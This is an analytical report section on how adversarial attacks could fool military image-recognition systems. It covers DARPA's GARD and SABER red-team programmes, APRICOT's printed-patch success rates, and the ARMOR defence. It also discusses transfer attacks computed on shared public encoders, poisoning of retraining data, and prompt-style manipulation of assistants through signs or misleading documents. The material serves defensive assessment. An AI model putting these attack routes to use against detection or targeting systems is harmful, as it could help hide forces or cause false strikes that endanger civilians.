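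The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses overhead images for the US government, is also buying more AI. Its priorities for 2025 included computing power and staff expertise (Albon 2025, *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*). In July 2026 it asked companies for software that detects changes on the ground worldwide (Vance 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). "Foundation GEOINT" in that title means base maps and similar reference data, so the name doesn't imply a foundation model. The same month, NGA asked industry about future analytic technologies more generally (Camden 2026, *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*). The US Navy has hired Vantor, a satellite-imagery company, to help "fingerprint" ships that hide their movements in the Pacific (Vincent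 2026, *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to 'fingerprint' dark fleets in the Pacific*).

*NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) describes the chipmaker Nvidia's open toolkit for building and adapting foundation models for satellite data. Agents built with the toolkit can run on satellites. Leidos, a defence contractor, and MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, are exploring its use, though the applications Casterline lists are civilian ones such as wildfire detection.

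### GARD and the photographed patches

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, the programme's public products include Armory, a testbed for defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defences. Google contributed practice examples of common defences.

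DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA's GARD programme was due to end in fiscal 2024, after passing some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that a sticker might hide an object from a model or make the model "misclassify that tank as a school bus". He called GARD's defences state of the art but gave no test results.

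One GARD product, *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), does contain field results. It used 60 printed patches, each about 25 cm across, designed to make a detector report an object that was not there. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone pictures of the patches in public places. The table shows how often, in per cent, each patch fooled the detector it was designed for.

| Detector | Chosen object, pasted digitally | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, pasted digitally | Any object, photographed |
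|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

Most of the targeted successes disappeared when the patches were printed and photographed. Part of the drop is due to size, because the digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture and the photographed ones usually covered about 2%. The success rates that count detection of any object probably overstate how well the attack works. In the digital test, detectors often classified square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which suggests that shape alone caused some of the errors.

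Patches designed to make the SSD object detector report a chosen object worked in 6% of photographs on SSD and 14% on another detector, Faster R-CNN. An opponent can therefore sometimes fool a detector without having its weights. The tests used conventional detectors and everyday scenes, so applying these rates to a military system would be guesswork.

### SABER tests real vehicles but smaller models

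A second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test whether laboratory attacks work in the field. DARPA argues in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations gave researchers complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The programme therefore pays for a red team to play the opponent.

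DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The red team gets no weights, passwords or back doors in advance, but it can print patches, disrupt sensors, break into computers to steal the weights, or tamper with the images used for retraining.

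DARPA treats earlier research as a large upper bound on what attacks can achieve in practice. That is reasonable for a given attack, which should work less well through a camera than on an image file. But an opponent may be able to do more than this research suggests, because most laboratory studies leave out other attack routes that SABER includes, such as poisoned training data.

The SABER exercises will provide little evidence about foundation models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists them as out of scope. The program focuses on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect rather than generate text or pictures. For drones, bidders were to assume a "small" discriminative model running on a graphics processor. A detector built on a foundation-model encoder such as DINOv2 is also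 discriminative, so the line between the two categories is not sharp, but nothing in the plan isolates the effect of a shared encoder.

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says that industry already tests generative and foundation models but neglects the classic machine learning in battlefield systems. A foundation model that picks out vehicles in drone video might get neither kind of test, because companies test assistants as products and SABER tests small models that run on vehicles.

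No exercise results appear to be public as of early December 2026. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced one for $4 million in May. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the schedule started with these contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise would end between March and June 2027. Much may stay secret even then, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The operational security risks of such systems "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* page.

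### What broad pretraining could offer a defender

Foundation models should help most with changes in imagery that no opponent designed, such as dust, snow or a new sensor. CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier classifiers when the source of the images changed. A military detector benefits only if its pretraining covered similar images and fine-tuning preserved what it learned from them.

A text-prompted detector can start looking for a new kind of vehicle as soon as someone types its name, which matters when an opponent brings in new equipment or decoys. A conventional detector first needs labelled examples, which are scarce. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of car detection from above, notes that a new camera site typically yields only hundreds of labelled images, because people must label them by hand and each site has its own height, angle and lighting. However, text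 prompting works only if the text encoder has learned the vehicle's name, and the result can depend heavily on which synonym the user types.

One adversarially trained encoder could also protect every system built on it. ΔCLIP protected LLaVA against small perturbations, but its robustness did not carry over to satellite images. Wang and colleagues add that robust pretrained models may not be available in practice, especially for object detection. The case for a shared encoder would be much stronger if an agency trained one on its own image archive and kept the weights secret. This is an inference from civilian results, since none of the programmes described here has announced such an encoder.

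A model with broad knowledge could also check whether a detection makes sense in its surroundings, for example by flagging a ship reported in a wheat field. The benefit depends on how often the check and the detector fail on the same images. Suppose an attack fools each of them 60% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools both 36% of the time. If they share an encoder and always fail together, it still fools both 60% of the time, so the check adds no protection.

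Context can mislead a detector too. Backgrounds contain many irrelevant cues, so Wang and colleagues trained their detector on pictures with everything except the cars blacked out, which made it more robust. A system might therefore do better with a detector that ignores the background and a separate model that uses a different encoder to assess the scene.

### One encoder in many systems

In one *ARMOR* test, the attacker computes a patch on a public pretrained detector, prints it and puts it on a car's roof to hide the car from an aerial camera. The defender uses the same detector, fine-tuned on fewer than 1,000 images from the site. Wang and colleagues consider this the most practical attack because the attacker needs no access to the finished system. They tested versions of YOLO, which are not foundation models, so armed forces that avoid foundation models but start from other public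 weights still give an opponent a surrogate on which to compute attacks.

How well that surrogate works depends on how much the defender has changed the weights. The perturbations that Pulfer and colleagues computed on the public DINOv2 usually fooled versions adapted by adding small matrices but rarely fooled fully fine-tuned ones. If military models behave the same way, which is again an inference, a lightly adapted public encoder is far more exposed than a fully fine-tuned one. An opponent who captures a drone and extracts its weights can compute perturbations on the model itself, without a surrogate.

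Foundation models can let one attack work against more systems, because many systems can share the same encoder. If ten systems each have a 10% chance of failing under an attack, one fails on average, whether or not they share an encoder. But the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their weaknesses are independent, and 10% if they share a single weakness. A shared encoder also justifies an attacker spending ten times as much to develop a perturbation, since it would work against ten systems. The defender gets a similar advantage because one repair can protect all ten, provided that each still works after the encoder changes.

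Armed forces can create this kind of dependence without a foundation model. DARPA designed the software for its RACER programme, including the neural networks, to run on any suitably equipped ground vehicle. If many vehicles used the same networks, an attack that worked on one might work on the others.

### Text inputs, retraining and small computers

Text prompts add an input to attack, but in a targeting system the operator normally writes them, so an opponent has to influence the text indirectly. A supplier might tamper with the tuned prompts. An AI assistant might read a misleading document along with the picture, or obey a sign in the scene, although the sign attack failed most of the time even at 5 metres. A detector that accepts only a fixed list of categories avoids these risks, but its users cannot name new targets.

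Small models take less work to make robust. Extending ΔCLIP to new sensors or larger perturbations would require repeating much of its large-scale training. *ARMOR* needs only the boxes that people have already drawn around the cars. It fine-tunes the detector normally, then trains it on pictures with blacked-out backgrounds and patches of random pixels on the cars. Finally, it mixes the original pictures back in so that the detector doesn't learn to report every region that isn't black.

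The detector's confidence on clean pictures stayed above 0.90. Under attack, its confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best competing defences, and tests with printed patches confirmed the gain. The attacks included patches designed with knowledge of the defence. But the main tests used one type of object and a fixed camera, and confidence does not measure the share of cars found.

Protecting a model at run time is even harder on a small computer. Wang and colleagues reject randomized smoothing for aerial detection because it needs thousands of model runs per frame. At 30 frames a second and 1,000 noisy copies per frame, a drone would have to run its detector 30,000 times a second. The limits on running a model without such protection are looser and may be shifting. DARPA assumed in March 2025 that drones carry small models, but by December 2026 Nvidia was offering tools for running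 geospatial agents in orbit.

### What an opponent can observe

Someone attacking a commercial assistant can submit an image, read the answer and try again, but a military system doesn't show its answers to the opponent. Attacks that need hundreds of queries are therefore unlikely to work if each query means waiting for another drone to fly over. The opponent can still watch which decoys draw fire and which vehicles escape, but each observation reveals little and comes late.

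Transfer attacks need much less feedback. In the VISTA experiments, questioning the commercial assistants first helped only slightly. Keeping a military model's outputs secret would therefore add little protection if the model resembled a public encoder as closely as those assistants apparently do. SABER should provide better evidence, because DARPA plans to vary the red team's access from full knowledge of the model to almost none. The red team can learn from each assessment, but it will not get answers from the defenders.

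### Missed targets and false targets

A patch that hides a tank and one that makes a system detect a tank that isn't there exploit similar weaknesses but have different consequences. If the system misses a real tank or mistakes it for a school bus, the tank remains free to move or attack. A false detection can waste a weapon, reveal the position of the force that fired it, or lead to a strike on civilians, for example if the system mistakes a school bus for a tank.

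Adding sensors reduces one of these errors but increases the other. SABER's drones will probably have an optical and a thermal camera, and the red team has to consider both. Suppose an opponent can fool each camera half the time, independently. If the system reports a target only when both cameras detect one, a decoy succeeds 25% of the time, but a real vehicle escapes 75% of the time because it only has to fool one camera. If a detection by either camera is enough, the two figures are reversed. A commander who worries most about civilian deaths would require both cameras to agree, while one protecting a base from approaching vehicles might not.

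Assessing the civilian harm caused by attacks on a model also requires a baseline without attacks. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose when US forces introduced AI into targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the rise, but the finding means that a later increase in false targets would not by itself prove that someone had deceived the model.

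Human review mainly catches false targets. A person who looks at the picture will usually notice that the reported vehicle is a printed square. They usually won't if the system passes on only a written description, because assistants fooled by altered images often gave plausible explanations for their wrong answers. An opponent could also overload the reviewers with cheap patches. At the rates in the APRICOT photographs, 100 patches photographed once each would produce 3 to 17 false detections of the object the opponent chose, although a military detector might respond quite differently.

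A reviewer who checks only what the system reports will not see the targets it missed. To find them, someone has to search a sample of the images in which the system found nothing, or compare its output with a source that does not depend on the same model.
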